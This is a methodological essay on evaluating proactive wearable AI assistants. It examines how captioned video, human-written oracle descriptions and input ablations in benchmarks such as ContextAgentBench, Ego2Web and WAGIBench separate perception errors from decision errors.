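| Qwen2.5-72B, no examples | 84.3 → 78.0 | 6.4 → 18.0 | 9.1 → 4.0 | 14.4 → 14.3 |
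| ContextAgent on Qwen2.5-7B | 89.4 → 85.0 | 1.3 → 5.0 | 9.1 → 10.0 | 45.9 → 47.9 |

All these scores date from 2025, when Yang and colleagues presented the work at NeurIPS, and the models are now old. *ProAgent* used the Lite set again in December 2025, with newer vision-language models such as Qwen3-VL that take the images directly. But it split the 300 items differently, using 120 (40%) for testing, so its results can't be compared directly with the earlier ones. Scores for the leading models of 2026 do not seem to have been published.

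Yang and colleagues don't state how many items they tested on, but the number can be inferred from their results. The figures for the text version fit a test set of 294 items. On the Lite set, nearly every accuracy and detection figure is a whole percentage, as 100 items would produce. (One row, for Llama-3.1-70B, has 85.7% accuracy, 3.5% missed detections and 10.7% false detections. These figures fit 28, 56 or 84 items, so that model may have skipped some.) With 100 items, an accuracy near 83% has a standard error of about 3.8 percentage points. GPT-4o's fall of 7 points with persona examples has a standard error of about 4, so chance could explain it. Qwen's fall of 15.5 points is more than three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

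The detection figures need correcting before they can be compared, because they are shares of all items and the two test sets have different proportions of items where the assistant should stay silent. In the text version, one model made false detections on 93 of the 294 items, so silence is right on at least 93. Help is right on at least 143, since 99 items need two or more tools and one model missed needed help on 44 of the others. Silence is therefore right on 32% to 51% of the text items. The same reasoning gives 51% to 58% for the Lite set.

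From these limits, we estimate that GPT-4o, with persona examples, missed 9% to 13% of the occasions for help on the text version and 27% to 31% on the Lite set. Qwen spoke on an estimated 9% to 14% of the quiet items in the text version and 36% to 41% of those in the Lite set. Both increases are larger than they appear in the raw figures. Sensitivity, measured as d′ in signal detection theory, fell from about 3.0 to between 2.3 and 2.4 for GPT-4o and from about 2.7 to 1.8 for Qwen. The threshold for speaking rose for GPT-4o and fell for Qwen.

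GPT-4o and Qwen appear to have worked from the same captions, so differences in the captions can't explain why GPT-4o stopped offering help when it was needed while Qwen started offering it when it wasn't. How a model acts on a thin description is part of its decision-making. The prompt also affects the results. Without examples in the prompt, Qwen changed in the opposite direction on the Lite set, where its missed detections nearly tripled and its false detections fell by more than half. Yang and colleagues drew the ten examples at random from the dataset, and a different draw might have produced another pattern. A rise in false detections from one version to the other is therefore poor evidence that the captioning model hallucinated.

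The scores for tool arguments are not clear evidence of perception errors, even though a caption that omits the name of a stop leaves the agent nothing to put into CheckBusSchedule. With persona examples, GPT-4o's score fell by 24 points and Qwen's by 29. Without examples, both hardly changed, and ContextAgent's score rose by two points. If the captions had simply lost the necessary names, ContextAgent's score should have fallen too.

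The perception account could still be consistent with this result. Without examples, the scores may already be so low that they cannot fall much further, especially as four of the 20 tools take no arguments and so cannot produce argument errors. ContextAgent was also trained on the Lite set's own training items, for five passes rather than one, and may have learned which arguments to expect. The argument score covers only correctly chosen tools, so each model is scored on a different set of calls. To settle the question, someone would have to read the failed calls and check whether the caption contained the right argument.

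### Why the fall is not an oracle gap

Measuring an oracle gap requires the same items and the same answers in both runs. The text and Lite scores come from different test items, and the two sets have different proportions of quiet items, which affects the score.

This problem would be easy to fix, because every Lite item began as text and the dataset and code are public. Running the models on the original texts of the 100 test items would make the two scores comparable. Yang and colleagues do not report doing this.

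Even this comparison wouldn't yield a clean oracle gap, because the original text describes the scene that the clip was supposed to resemble, rather than the clip itself. Suppose that on 5 of the 100 items the captions omit a cue that the clip contains, and on another 5 the clip never contained the cue. If the agent errs on all ten, its accuracy falls by ten points, but only five of those points are perception error. An accurate description of each clip would separate the two cases, because it would include the cue for the first five items but not for the others.

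The choice of footage has the opposite effect. People who upload stock clips tend to hold the camera steady and film in good light, and someone searching for "a person reading a menu" picks a clip in which the menu is easy to see. Footage from glasses worn by someone running for a bus is shakier and less clear. The captioning model therefore probably makes fewer mistakes on the Lite set than it would in use, so the fall in scores understates how much perception errors would lower them on real recordings.

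Mismatched clips increase the fall in accuracy from written scenes to captioned video, and clear footage reduces it, but nobody has measured either effect. GPT-4o's seven-point fall is therefore compatible with a large perception problem on real glasses and with almost none on these clips. The scores show only that, at least for Qwen, accuracy above 90% on written scenes doesn't carry over to captioned video.

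### Better perception or a familiar style

In one experiment, Yang and colleagues changed only the captions, replacing those from their tailored prompt, which includes sample descriptions, with plain, uninstructed ones. They tested three versions of ContextAgent on the Lite set. Accuracy fell from 85% to 83% for the version built on Qwen2.5-7B, from 83% to 80% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 84% to 79% for DeepSeek-R1-7B.

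On 100 items, these are net losses of two, three and five items. Even in the most favourable case for the tailored prompt, where five verdicts changed and all five got worse without it, chance alone would produce a result this one-sided about once in 16 tries. All three results favour the tailored prompt, but they aren't independent, because they share the clips and probably the captions.

Tailored captions also affected the two models' errors differently. For DeepSeek, they cut missed detections from 10% to 5% and left false detections at 11%, as expected from better access to cues. For Qwen, they cut missed detections from 9% to 5% but raised false detections from 8% to 10%, so part of the change looks like a greater tendency to respond.

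Yang and colleagues attribute the benefit to the captions' content. In their example, a plain caption describes the user sitting on the floor and tying a shoe, while a tailored one mentions the gym and its equipment. Knowing that the wearer is in a gym can help an assistant suggest something useful, and the plain caption doesn't include that information.

But the tailored prompt also sets a style. It instructs the captioning model to write the "Vision" field of a training example for a proactive assistant, copy the pattern of the samples and refer to "the user". The benchmark's text items also have a "Vision" field, and their correct answers were written to fit such text. Captions in this style may help even if they contain no additional facts, because the reasoning model has encountered many like them. It's also unclear whether Yang and colleagues retrained the reasoning model on the plain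 captions. If they trained it on tailored captions and used plain ones only in the test, the unfamiliar wording alone could lower its score by a few points.

Rewriting the captions could distinguish these explanations. An experimenter would put the plain captions into the benchmark's style without adding facts, and put the tailored captions into a different style without removing any. The tailored prompt improves perception if accuracy depends on the facts in the captions. If accuracy depends on the wording instead, the prompt adapts the captions to the benchmark, and the benefit might vanish with a reasoning model trained on different data. A simpler check is to have people watch the clips and count how often each kind of caption mentions the decisive cue.

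Removing the persona from both training and testing lowers accuracy on the Lite set by 11 or 12 points for all three versions, at least twice the largest effect of the captioning prompt. The persona is written text, so no camera or captioning model can get it wrong. It may also hint at the answer more directly than anything a real device would know about its owner, because the same author, human or machine, wrote the persona and the answer as parts of one item. A score on the Lite set therefore combines machine perception of the scene with error-free information about the person.

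### Answers derived from narrations and captions

Some benchmarks start from real recordings but still take their answers from text. *PARSE-Ego4D* (Abreu, Do and colleagues, 2024) added suggestions for an assistant to Ego4D, a collection of 3,670 hours of egocentric video. Ego4D comes with narrations, which are short sentences by human annotators describing what the wearer does. Gemini Pro, a language model, received up to 200 of these sentences at a time, without any images. It wrote a question the wearer might ask, when they might ask it, and the action augmented-reality glasses should take in response, such as running a search or setting a timer.

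Only the checking stage used video. Nearly 1,500 people watched clips and rated whether each suggestion made sense, whether it would be helpful unasked and whether the action was correct. Of the 18,360 suggestions, only 4,410 (24%) had an average rating of at least 4 out of 5 on all three questions. This filter removes suggestions that the video contradicts, but it can't add what the narrator left out. If the narration says that the wearer picks up a glass but omits the wasp inside it, the raters will never see a suggestion about the wasp. An agent that detects the wasp in the video and warns the wearer then won't match the reference answer, because it used information missing from the narration.

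A model that receives the narrations has the opposite advantage, since it reads the text that the answers came from. The narrator has already chosen which parts of the scene to mention. The baseline of Abreu and colleagues is an extreme case, because Gemini Pro was tested on the same kind of text it had used to produce the answers. When the input included the wearer's question, it chose the correct action type out of six on 63.6% of the test items. Always choosing the most common type would have been correct on 42.8%.

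So access to the source of the answers doesn't guarantee a high score. The model disagreed with its own earlier output on more than a third of the items, even though people had confirmed those answers. These disagreements can't be perception errors, because the model was working from written descriptions. Some may come from ambiguity in the action types. For example, a question about a recipe could go to the search tool or the step-by-step guidance tool. Abreu and colleagues left tests on the video itself for later. If a model scored 55% from the video, we could not attribute the nine-point drop from the narration score to perception, because the narrations contain a person's choice of what matters as well as accurate facts.

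The second task in PARSE-Ego4D asks the agent for a suggestion without giving it the wearer's question, which is closer to what a proactive agent does. But the agent receives a signal that the wearer wants something, such as a button press, at a moment taken from the reference suggestions, so it never has to decide whether to stay silent. Its score depends on the probability it assigns to the exact question and action in the reference answer, so a useful suggestion that Gemini Pro didn't generate gets no credit. The 2024 baseline again worked only from narrations, and it scored only slightly better than a random choice among the 500 most frequent suggestions.

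Training data can also contain answers derived from text. *EgoLife* (2025) combines a week of recordings from six people with about 3,000 questions on what happened and on the participants' habits. Its clip-level model, EgoGPT, was trained on captions and questions that the researchers generated from the existing annotations of nine egocentric datasets. One of these, HoloAssist, contributed almost 34,000 questions from about nine hours of video, roughly one per second. A model trained this way learns to report the kinds of detail that annotators write down, but a wearer's needs may depend on details they leave out.

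The meaning of a score on the 3,000 test questions depends on whether the question writers worked from the video or from captions. *EgoSelf* (2026), a personal assistant tested on EgoLife, transcribes speech with Whisper and searches text captions for relevant moments. If the question writers also used captions, such a system would have an advantage over one that processes the video frames, and its good score would be weak evidence that it perceives well. If they watched the video, that advantage would disappear, and a wrong answer could more plausibly come from a detail missing from the captions.

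*ProAgent* bases the answers for its field recordings on the recordings themselves. Twenty volunteers in five cities recorded 92 hours of video. They then watched their own videos, marked the periods when they would have welcomed help and described the help they had in mind. The mismatch in the Lite set can't arise here because no clips had to be found to fit a written story. The test also includes the camera's blur and poor framing.

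The wearers' labels have another weakness, because the wearers know more than their devices recorded. One participant wanted price comparisons for electronics and other expensive things but not for cheap everyday goods. The agent correctly recognized that this person was looking at products, but its offer to compare prices was a false detection. Unless the participant's persona mentioned this preference or the agent had learned it from earlier reactions, the agent could not have determined from the recording that the offer was unwanted.

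## Replacing the agent's perception with accurate descriptions

A description written from a recording can show what an agent missed in it, unlike the written scenes in ContextAgentBench, which weren't based on the recording. The description has to correct the agent's perception without making inferences that the agent should make itself.

### Five runs on the same clips

The experimenter runs the same agent on the same clips five times, with the same instructions, persona, tools and reference answers, and changes only the information the agent gets about the scene. In the first (blind) run, the agent gets no recording. In the second it gets machine captions from its own model, and in the third, machine captions from another model. In the fourth it gets an oracle description written by people, and in the fifth, the raw recording.

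| Comparison | What a difference indicates |
|---|---|
| Raw recording and blind run | How much the score depends on the recording at all |
| Own captions and raw recording | What the agent loses or gains when it works from text |
| Another model's captions and own captions | Which model's captions serve this agent better |
| Oracle and own captions | Errors and omissions in the agent's captions, with text on both sides |
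| Oracle and raw recording | The oracle gap, which mixes better perception with the change to text |
| Oracle and a perfect score | Decision errors, plus faults in the descriptions and reference answers |

Suppose an agent scores 60% on raw video and 75% with oracle descriptions, an oracle gap of 15 points. If it scores 55% with its own captions, the captions omit information that the model can use from the frames, and the gap between its own captions and the oracle descriptions is 20 points. If it scores 68% with its own captions, putting the scene into words first accounts for 8 of the 15 points, and at most 7 can come from the annotators' more accurate perception.

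The blind run probably underestimates how often the agent is right without the cue. An agent that overlooks the departing bus still sees a street and a shelter, which help it guess, while a blind agent has only the persona and perhaps the time of day. An oracle description with the cue deleted comes closer to what an agent has to work with when it misses the cue.

Comparing two captioning models takes the least work of any part of the design, and such comparisons predate the proactive benchmarks. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *HCQA @ Ego4D EgoSchema Challenge 2024*, used captions to answer multiple-choice questions about three-minute egocentric clips. With GPT-3.5 as the reasoning model, accuracy was 46.6%, 51.2% and 51.8% for three different captioning models. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o while keeping the best captioning model raised accuracy to 58.8%. The choice of reasoning model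 therefore mattered slightly more than the choice of captioning model (7 points against 5), but both figures depend on which models were tested. If all three captioning models missed the same cues, swapping one for another would not reveal the omission.

### Machine captions in *Ego2Web*

*Ego2Web* has three of the five runs: blind, another model's captions and raw video. Its agents are not proactive, because they receive an explicit instruction and never have to decide whether to help. The benchmark has 500 tasks, each tied to a three-minute clip from Ego4D. Qwen3-VL captioned the clips, GPT-5 used the captions to write tasks for popular websites, and annotators checked and corrected the results. In one task, the agent has to search Amazon for the second boxed snack bar that a shopper picks up in the clip, match the flavour printed on the box, and report the calories and sugar per bar. The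 agents work on live websites and may take up to 40 steps.

The table gives success rates in percent. Gemini-3.1-Pro wrote the captions for both agents.

| Tasks | Gemini-3-Flash, blind | Gemini-3-Flash, captions | Gemini-3-Flash, raw video | GPT-5.4, captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (230) | 2.6 | 13.0 | 38.2 | 14.3 |
| Finding media (132) | 7.5 | 29.5 | 50.7 | 29.5 |
| Looking up knowledge (92) | 5.4 | 39.1 | 75.0 | 39.1 |
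| Local places and maps (31) | 3.2 | 38.7 | 48.3 | 29.0 |
| Others (15) | 0.0 | 6.6 | 13.3 | 6.6 |
| All (500) | 4.4 | 23.6 | 48.2 | 23.6 |

The low blind score shows that the tasks need the video and that machine captions can't serve as an oracle. If an experimenter had treated these captions as accurate and complete, the oracle gap would have been −24.6 points, which would suggest that better perception harms the agent.

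A sample caption, which describes a shop visit in 36 five-second entries, shows how captions can omit details that a task needs. A hand takes "a blue can of Nos energy drink" from the refrigerator, and 40 seconds later the cashier holds a blue can "appearing to be Red Bull". There may be two cans, or the caption may have misidentified one. Later the cashier scans "a pinkish bottle" and "a small rectangular packaged snack". Even with perfect reasoning, nobody could look up the snack's calories from this text. Successes on shopping tasks, which depend on brands and packaging, rise from 30 with captions to 88 with video. Successes on tasks involving local places and maps rise by only three, although *Ego2Web* lists this category among those with especially large improvements.

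The experiment doesn't fully support the conclusion that text can't substitute for video. It tested only one model's captions, and a person could have paused the clip and written down the brand of the snack. The tasks also favored video, since the prompt for GPT-5 required tasks that "cannot be solved using captions alone". And the captioning model didn't have the instruction, while an agent with raw video can use the instruction to look for the second snack bar. A proactive agent has no such instruction, so captions written in advance may put it at less of a disadvantage.

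The format also affects the ranking of the agents. GPT-5.4 is 24.6 points behind Gemini-3-Flash in the main results, but the difference disappears when both get captions. GPT-5.4 may be just as good at web tasks and have scored lower because its input was worse. However, the two agents also operate the browser through different software, so the comparison isn't fully controlled.

The two caption columns are suspiciously similar. Multiplying the success rates by the number of tasks gives 118 successes for each agent, including 39 in media, 36 in knowledge and one in the last category. The agents differ only in shopping, where Gemini has 30 successes and GPT-5.4 has 33, and in local places, where Gemini has 12 and GPT-5.4 has 9. If the two agents succeeded independently at these rates, the probability of all three matches would be about one in a thousand. Shared captions and tasks make matches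 more likely than that, so this could be chance, but it could also be a copying error between two tables. The conference supplement to *Ego2Web* repeats the GPT-5.4 figures, and the *Ego2Web* project page repeated both sets in May 2026 without noting a correction. The 23.6% for Gemini, and everything that follows from it, is provisional until somebody reruns the caption condition or publishes the individual results.

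### How to write an oracle description

People have to write the oracle descriptions, and the instructions they get determine what the oracle run measures. The annotators should not know the reference answer, the kinds of help on the benchmark's list or, if possible, that the test is about assistants. Hindsight can also distort their descriptions. An annotator who has watched the whole clip knows that the bus leaves, and may write "a bus about to depart" for a moment when it was only standing there. Playing the clip in short segments, and locking each description before the next segment starts, prevents this. Annotators may rewatch earlier footage but not skip ahead.

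The level of detail has to be fixed in advance. One workable rule is eight statements for every five seconds, covering the place, the people, objects near the wearer's hands, readable text, movement and sound. For the woman who missed her bus, one segment might read:

*The wearer runs along a pavement. A shelter with the sign "University" is ahead on the left. A blue bus moves away from the kerb with its doors closed. Two people sit in the shelter. A cyclist passes on the right. The shop behind the shelter has its shutter down. An engine gets louder. It is getting dark.*

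Most of the details in the description are irrelevant, and they should stay in. The description also doesn't state that the wearer has missed her bus, because the agent is supposed to infer both that the bus was hers and that she missed it. Descriptions of clips in which the agent should stay silent need the same number of statements in the same form. Without this requirement, annotators write more when something happens, and the agent could learn to offer help whenever a description is long.

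A second annotator watches the clip and lists what the description should contain, then reads the description and checks each statement. A third person settles the disagreements. *Minerva-Ego* (Nagrani, Uijlings et al., 2026) used a similar procedure to check questions about egocentric video. New annotators tried to answer each question, and where they went wrong, a third group compared both versions and corrected the item.

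Even a few finished descriptions that omit the cue make the measured gap too small, so their frequency is worth reporting. In the earlier example of an agent that perceives 70% of the cues, perfect descriptions raised the score from 65% to 80%. If one description in ten lacks the cue, the score rises only to 75%, and the measured gap is 10 points instead of 15.

The experimenter also has to choose whether annotators describe the full video or only the frames the agent receives. An agent that gets one frame per second may miss a sign that was legible for half a second, while a person with the full video can replay that moment. If annotators describe the full video, facts missing from the agent's frames count as perception errors, whereas descriptions of the frames alone test only how well the agent reads its input. Writing both versions for even 50 clips would show whether a better model or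 a higher frame rate is more promising.

### When the description does the noticing

The most serious flaw of oracle descriptions is that they can pick out the relevant fact for the agent. If the description is only "A bus pulls away from the stop as the wearer runs towards it," almost any language model will suggest the next departure. In a 30-second clip described by the rule above, the departing bus is one of 48 facts, and on the street it is one of thousands of details. In both cases, the agent has to recognise that the bus, unlike the shutter and the cyclist, gives it a reason to speak.

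A description that contains only the cue therefore both corrects perception and makes the decision easier. As a result, the measured oracle gap is too large and too few decision errors remain. A team that trusted the result would buy a better camera, but its agent would still fail to act on the departing buses it detected.

The control is to test the agent both with full descriptions and with the cue alone. If it scores 60% on raw video, 66% with full descriptions and 78% with the cue alone, accurate facts add 6 points and knowing which fact matters adds another 12. Under the definitions used here, an agent that ignores a cue in its description makes a decision error, though in a person we might well call it inattention.

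Full descriptions do not remove the flaw entirely, because annotators choose their eight statements and people tend to choose what strikes them. Listing the facts in order of time or position helps, as does banning words such as "just" and "unfortunately". To check the descriptions, one group of people can read them without watching the clips and pick the most important statement in each, while another group watches the clips and names the most important fact. If the readers pick the cue much more often than the viewers do, the wording is revealing it.

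Experiments by Nagrani and colleagues show how much selection can go unnoticed in an oracle, even one that contains no description. Their benchmark has 1,160 multiple-choice questions about kitchen recordings, each with five options and a human explanation of the steps to the answer. They circled and named the objects mentioned in the explanation, and chose frames in which those objects appeared. These hints indicate where and when to look, but the model still has to interpret the picture, so they are a partial oracle.

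With 256 frames, Gemini 2.5 Pro (now an old model) rose from 44.5% without hints to 50.3% with them. It scored 27.5% without any video, and people scored 91.8%. Nagrani and colleagues take this as support for their view that current models fail mainly at perceiving and locating things. But the hints closed only 5.8 of the 47.3 points between the model and people. The rest of the gap could come from misread frames, which the hints do not correct, or from bad reasoning. Part of the gain may also come from seeing more of the important moments, since the model scored 49.1% with 512 frames and no hints.

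The hints also reveal which objects matter, in addition to where they are. One question asks which object the wearer touches third after taking the oil and opening a drawer, with knife, spatula, knob, pan and spoon as the options. The explanation mentions the spoon, the pan and the knob. A model that finds labels on some of these, but never on a knife or spatula, can rule out those two wrong answers without following the hand. When Gemini named the objects to look for and a detector located them, the hints contained no knowledge of the answer, and accuracy rose only to 47.0%. The other 3.3 points reflect both more accurate locations and a human's knowledge of which objects mattered, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

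### Lost detail, easier reasoning and leaked answers

A description may omit something that the agent could have used, which lowers the oracle score and makes the gap too small. Text conveys some details poorly, such as the exact speed of a car or the expression on a face. To check for lost detail, one group of people can decide whether and how to help using only the descriptions, while another group decides using the recordings. If the readers do worse, the descriptions are incomplete. A check that takes less labor could follow the procedure of *EgoCaptioner* (2026), a study of egocentric captioning in which Gemini 3.8 Flash answers questions about a video from the caption alone. People who have not read the descriptions would write factual questions about each clip, and the share that a good model can answer from the text would measure the text's coverage.

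Another remedy is to supply the recording along with the description, so that no information is lost. Wang and colleagues did this in two-stage experiments on abstract puzzles. These experiments did not involve wearable video, but they are the most carefully designed version of the method. In the first stage, a model describes each image in words. In the second, a model receives the images and the descriptions together and solves the puzzle. In an oracle run, however, the agent may rely on its own misreading of the recording over the description. It is therefore best to run the agent both with and without the recording. If it does better with the description alone, the images are misleading or distracting it.

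Language models may also reason better over text than over pixels, even when they have the same facts. An agent might register the bus in both forms but connect it with the timetable only when it reads the word "bus". The oracle gap would then make a reasoning problem look like a perception problem. In tests by Wang and colleagues, when GPT-4o described the images itself before solving the puzzles, its success rate rose from 8% to 20% on Mini-ARC and from 62% to 73% on Bongard-LOGO, a set of line drawings to be sorted by a hidden concept.

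Wang and colleagues attribute these gains solely to better perception, because the descriptions do not make the underlying rule easier to find. When they inspected the models' written reasoning on 100 Bongard-LOGO puzzles, they found that perception errors fell from 32 to 13, while reasoning errors rose from 6 to 14. But the same model looked at the same images in both conditions. With the descriptions, it also had a second pass over the images, a prompt that directed it to objects, colours and shapes, and a text to reason over. Any of these could have helped, but only the first two plausibly improve perception.

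A proactive benchmark can test for this with the agent's own captions, as in the comparison of five runs. It can also restrict the analysis to clips where the agent correctly answers a direct question about the cue from the video. If oracle descriptions still raise the score on those clips, the improvement can't come from making the cue visible. The text format may help, or the descriptions may mention something, such as a bus, that the agent can find when asked but doesn't notice otherwise.

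Stronger captions worked much better on the puzzles than in *Ego2Web*. On 50 tasks from ACRE, the puzzles about a board that lights up, LLaVA-1.5 made 25 perception errors with its own descriptions and none with GPT-4o's, while its reasoning errors went from 7 to 9. When only a few plain objects are in view, a machine caption can be almost as accurate as an oracle. It may not be for video of a shop from a head-worn camera, so experimenters have to check the captions against the material they are using.

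Finally, a description can leak the answer through its length, its wording or a fact that nobody could have known at the time. Wang and colleagues guarded against one kind of leak by having the model describe each image separately, so the text could not mention a pattern across several images. The locked segments guard against the same kind of leak in egocentric clips. A direct test for leaks is to delete the statement containing the cue and rerun the agent. Its score should drop to roughly that of an agent that missed the cue. If it stays near the oracle score, the other statements are revealing the answer.

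The raw run can also leak information if the recording includes a person's spoken account of the scene, which makes the gap between the raw run and the run with descriptions too small. *EgoTools* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 questions about tool use, includes corrected human narrations and dense captions of its videos but withholds both from the models it tests. Models that can process sound receive the audio with the spoken narration removed.

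### A paired example with 200 clips

Suppose help is due in each of 200 clips. The agent gets 120 right from the raw recordings and 150 with oracle descriptions, so the oracle gap is 15 points. Because both runs use the same clips, we can also count how the individual results changed:

| | Right with oracle | Wrong with oracle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with raw recording | 105 | 15 | 120 |
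| Wrong with raw recording | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

McNemar's test asks whether the changes go in one direction more than chance would produce. It ignores the 140 clips with the same result in both runs. If the descriptions made no difference on balance, the other 60 should split about evenly between improvements and deteriorations, like 60 tosses of a coin. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum:

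(45 − 15)² / (45 + 15) = 900 / 60 = 15

If there were no real difference, this chi-squared statistic (with one degree of freedom) would be 15 or more about once in 10,000 times. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 8 to 22 points. Treating the runs as two separate samples of 200 clips would widen it to between 6 and 24.

A small gap is much harder to establish. If 35 clips had improved and 25 had got worse, the gap would be 5 points and the statistic would be 1.67, a value exceeded by chance about one time in five. The test also assumes that the clips are independent. If all 200 come from ten wearers, the experimenter should compute the interval by resampling whole wearers instead of single clips.

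The agent may have been right only by luck on the 15 clips that went from right to wrong, so these clips don't prove that the descriptions left out a detail. Suppose the agent perceives the cue from raw video in only 80 of the 200 clips, decides correctly three times in four when it has the cue, and guesses right half the time when it doesn't. It then gets 60 of those 80 clips right and 60 of the other 120, for a total of 120. The descriptions give it the cue in those other 120 clips too. A quarter of the 60 lucky guesses, or 15, become wrong decisions, and three quarters of the 60 unlucky ones, or 45, become right ones. These results match the table above, even though no description is faulty.

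If the agent got the 15 clips right by luck, its perception is worse than its raw score suggests, and its decisions need work as well. If the descriptions left out details, better ones might bring the oracle score up to 165, and the gap would be 22.5 points instead of 15. The run with the cue deleted helps distinguish the two cases, because an agent that guesses right half the time should score about 50% there. If it scores 5%, luck can explain only a few of the 15. Someone then has to watch those clips and compare them with the descriptions.

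Some of the changes will be noise, since most models do not give the same output every time. Running the raw condition twice measures this noise. If 8 clips improve and 8 get worse between two identical runs, noise could account for about half of the 15 deteriorations and some of the 45 improvements. On average, it does not affect the net gap of 30 clips. The experimenter should also repeat the comparison on clips in which silence is right, because a list of accurate facts may lead an agent to comment on them.

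### Why no proactive benchmark has an oracle score yet

No proactive benchmark for wearable devices seems to have published a run with human-written oracle descriptions of its own clips, though one could be in an appendix. Several have texts that look suitable, but each has one of the flaws above. The scenes in ContextAgentBench describe other footage. The volunteers who recorded the field data for *ProAgent* wrote down the help they wanted, which would give the agent the answer instead of a description of the scene. Veerabadran and colleagues have "script cues" for their recordings. They found that a grading model with these cues could stand in for human graders, whereas noise in machine-written video descriptions reduced its agreement with people. If the agent were given the script cues, they would clearly point out what it is supposed to notice itself. Silence is also never right in their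 benchmark, so even a well-made oracle run on it would not test the decision to speak.

The amount of work is probably part of the reason. The EgoServe benchmark of Gong and colleagues contains about 128 hours of video, or about 92,000 five-second segments. If an annotator needs two minutes to write eight careful statements about each segment, the descriptions would take more than 3,000 hours, not counting the time to check them. The recordings also span several days, and a reminder may depend on something that happened the day before. Even a careful description of a single clip could therefore lack the cue.

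Describing a sample is practical, though. Two hundred 30-second clips contain 1,200 segments, which would take 40 hours to describe at the same speed and perhaps another 40 to check. The 300 public items with video or sound from Yang and colleagues would be an easy place to start. EgoServe would be more informative about real use if the experimenters chose occasions caused by something in the preceding half minute and matched them with quiet moments from the same recordings.

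## Removing, cleaning and degrading the inputs

In an input ablation, the experimenter reruns the test with one input changed and compares the scores. This takes much less work than an oracle run because nobody has to describe the clips.

Suppose the agent that accompanies the woman at the bus stop receives video, a transcript and the contents of her phone. Removing the transcript shows whether the agent needs it. Cleaning the phone data, for instance by deleting all but the calendar entry for the appointment she is about to miss, shows whether the other data makes the agent perform worse. Degrading the video gradually from one frame per second to one per minute shows how the score depends on the frame rate.

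### Cues with a known source

An ablation is easier to interpret if the experimenter knows which input contains the cue. This is hard to establish in natural recordings, so Veerabadran and colleagues scripted the cues in WAGIBench. They wrote 165 scripts, had 348 people act them out while wearing Meta's Aria glasses, and kept 3,477 recordings. Each script specifies the wearer's goal and labels every cue with the input that contains it. A visual cue might be the wearer looking at an empty ingredient box, and an audio cue might be the wearer singing to warm up her voice. A cue in the app data might be a calendar entry for a trip, and a cue in the wearer's history might be a habit of meditating in bed.

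The app data are synthetic. For each recording, Veerabadran and colleagues drew a phone owner from 50 invented people, and a language model filled seven apps, including a calendar, messages and notes, with about 8,900 characters of text in total. Only about a quarter of the recordings have a relevant cue in these apps. The history covers up to five earlier recordings by the same person, giving machine captions, transcripts and the person's goal for each. In 535 cases, one of the earlier recordings comes from the same script as the current one, and the others are irrelevant.

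The best model chose the right goal from four options in 84% of cases when the wrong options resembled the right one, and people chose it in 93%. With less similar options, the figures were 91% and 97%. These results come from 584 questions that depend only on video and sound and on which the annotators had agreed closely. People found the app data and histories too long to read in the rating tool, so nobody knows how often a person could infer the goals that depend on that information.

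The nine-point difference mixes perception and decision errors. People could play the video with its sound, but the models received 32 still frames and a transcript. Veerabadran and colleagues sort some of the models' failures by likely cause. The perception failures include a clip of a wearer who crosses items off a to-do list until she reaches "file taxes". Everyone who watched the clip chose the search about filing taxes, but the models averaged only 25%. The failures of intuition include a clip of a wearer who looks at her laundry and checks a coin purse. Everyone correctly chose the search for a laundromat, but half of the models' answers were wrong, and some suggested looking up how to clean a vacuum cleaner. A model that overlooked the coin purse could make the same mistake, so this may be a perception error too.

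When the models had to write the goal themselves, the best of them, GPT-4.1, scored 55% on the full dataset, compared with 88% on multiple choice. Veerabadran and colleagues describe this as producing relevant goals 55% of the time. But the figure is an average in which a borderline goal counts as half, so 40% relevant and 30% borderline goals would also give 55%. The options help a model by telling it what to look for, and weaker models depend on them more. Qwen2.5-VL-3B fell from 72% on multiple choice to 25% on its own goals. (All these models are now old.)

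### Removing an input

Veerabadran and colleagues ran each model on video alone and then with another input added, using only recordings in which that input contains a cue. The largest gains were 35% on multiple choice and 30% on written goals. Transcripts helped more than app data or history.

In one recording, the wearer arrives at a sports court, gets hurt and says she should look for a chiropractor. Given only the frames, Qwen2.5-VL-72B made a suggestion that suited the scene but not the injury. With the transcript, it suggested a search for a chiropractor with free appointments. Its first suggestion was wrong, but it wasn't a bad decision given the information it had. Errors caused by removing an input shouldn't count as evidence of poor judgement.

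A gain also doesn't prove that the cue was missing from the other inputs. In another recording, the wearer reads a to-do list aloud and wonders how to file her taxes. The same model suggested relaxing music based on the frames, but suggested a search about filing taxes once it had the transcript. If the list was legible in the video, the transcript made up for a visual error, and a model with better vision might not need it.

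The opposite mistake is possible when two inputs contain overlapping cues. In an example on Stanford AIMS Lab's page for the *WAGIBench* benchmark, a wearer takes a fish-oil capsule while a reminder to take it goes off on her phone. An agent might work out from either cue that she wants a daily reminder. Removing only the video or only the phone data might then leave the score unchanged, and each input would look unnecessary. The experimenter has to remove both to find out that the agent needs at least one.

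Reporting which errors change when an input is removed also helps. In *ProAgent*'s field test, removing the wearer's persona lowered F1 by 15.1%, and removing the agent's short-term history lowered it by 21.2%. The persona mainly improved recall, because some people's wishes are hard to infer from the scene alone. The history mainly reduced false detections, because it includes the agent's recent offers and helps it avoid repeating them. An agent that repeats an offer because it has no record of the first may have perceived the scene correctly.

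### Cleaning an input

App data and history helped less than transcripts, and Veerabadran and colleagues suspected that irrelevant material was hiding the cues. They therefore tested clean versions that kept only the app entries generated from the cue and only the history episode from the same script. Cleaning the app data improved performance by up to 12%, and cleaning the history improved it by up to 5.6%. Large models gained less than small ones, probably because they were already better at ignoring irrelevant material.

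These gains measure selection, which lies between perception and decision. A calendar entry reaches the model as exact text, so blur and noise can't corrupt it. If a model makes the right suggestion when given one entry, but not when given the same entry among dozens of others, it can read and use the entry but fails to pick it out. This is a decision error, like ignoring a cue in an oracle description. However, a filter that removes irrelevant entries could be enough to fix it, without improving the model's judgement about when and how to help.

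However, an entry shown alone is also a hint, like an oracle description that contains only the cue, and the 12% includes the effect of this hint. An experimenter could estimate this effect by removing the irrelevant entries gradually. If the score rises steadily as they are removed, they were distracting the model. If it rises only after the last one is removed, the hint probably explains most of the gain.

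The clean history reveals even more, because it includes the wearer's goal in the earlier episode. One wearer, getting ready for bed, wants white noise for 1 minute 48 seconds, and the matching episode records that she once chose white noise for 2 minutes 6 seconds. A model could nearly solve the item by copying the earlier goal. The gain from cleaning may still be small, either because the models had already found the right episode among the five or because they ignored it even when it was the only one.

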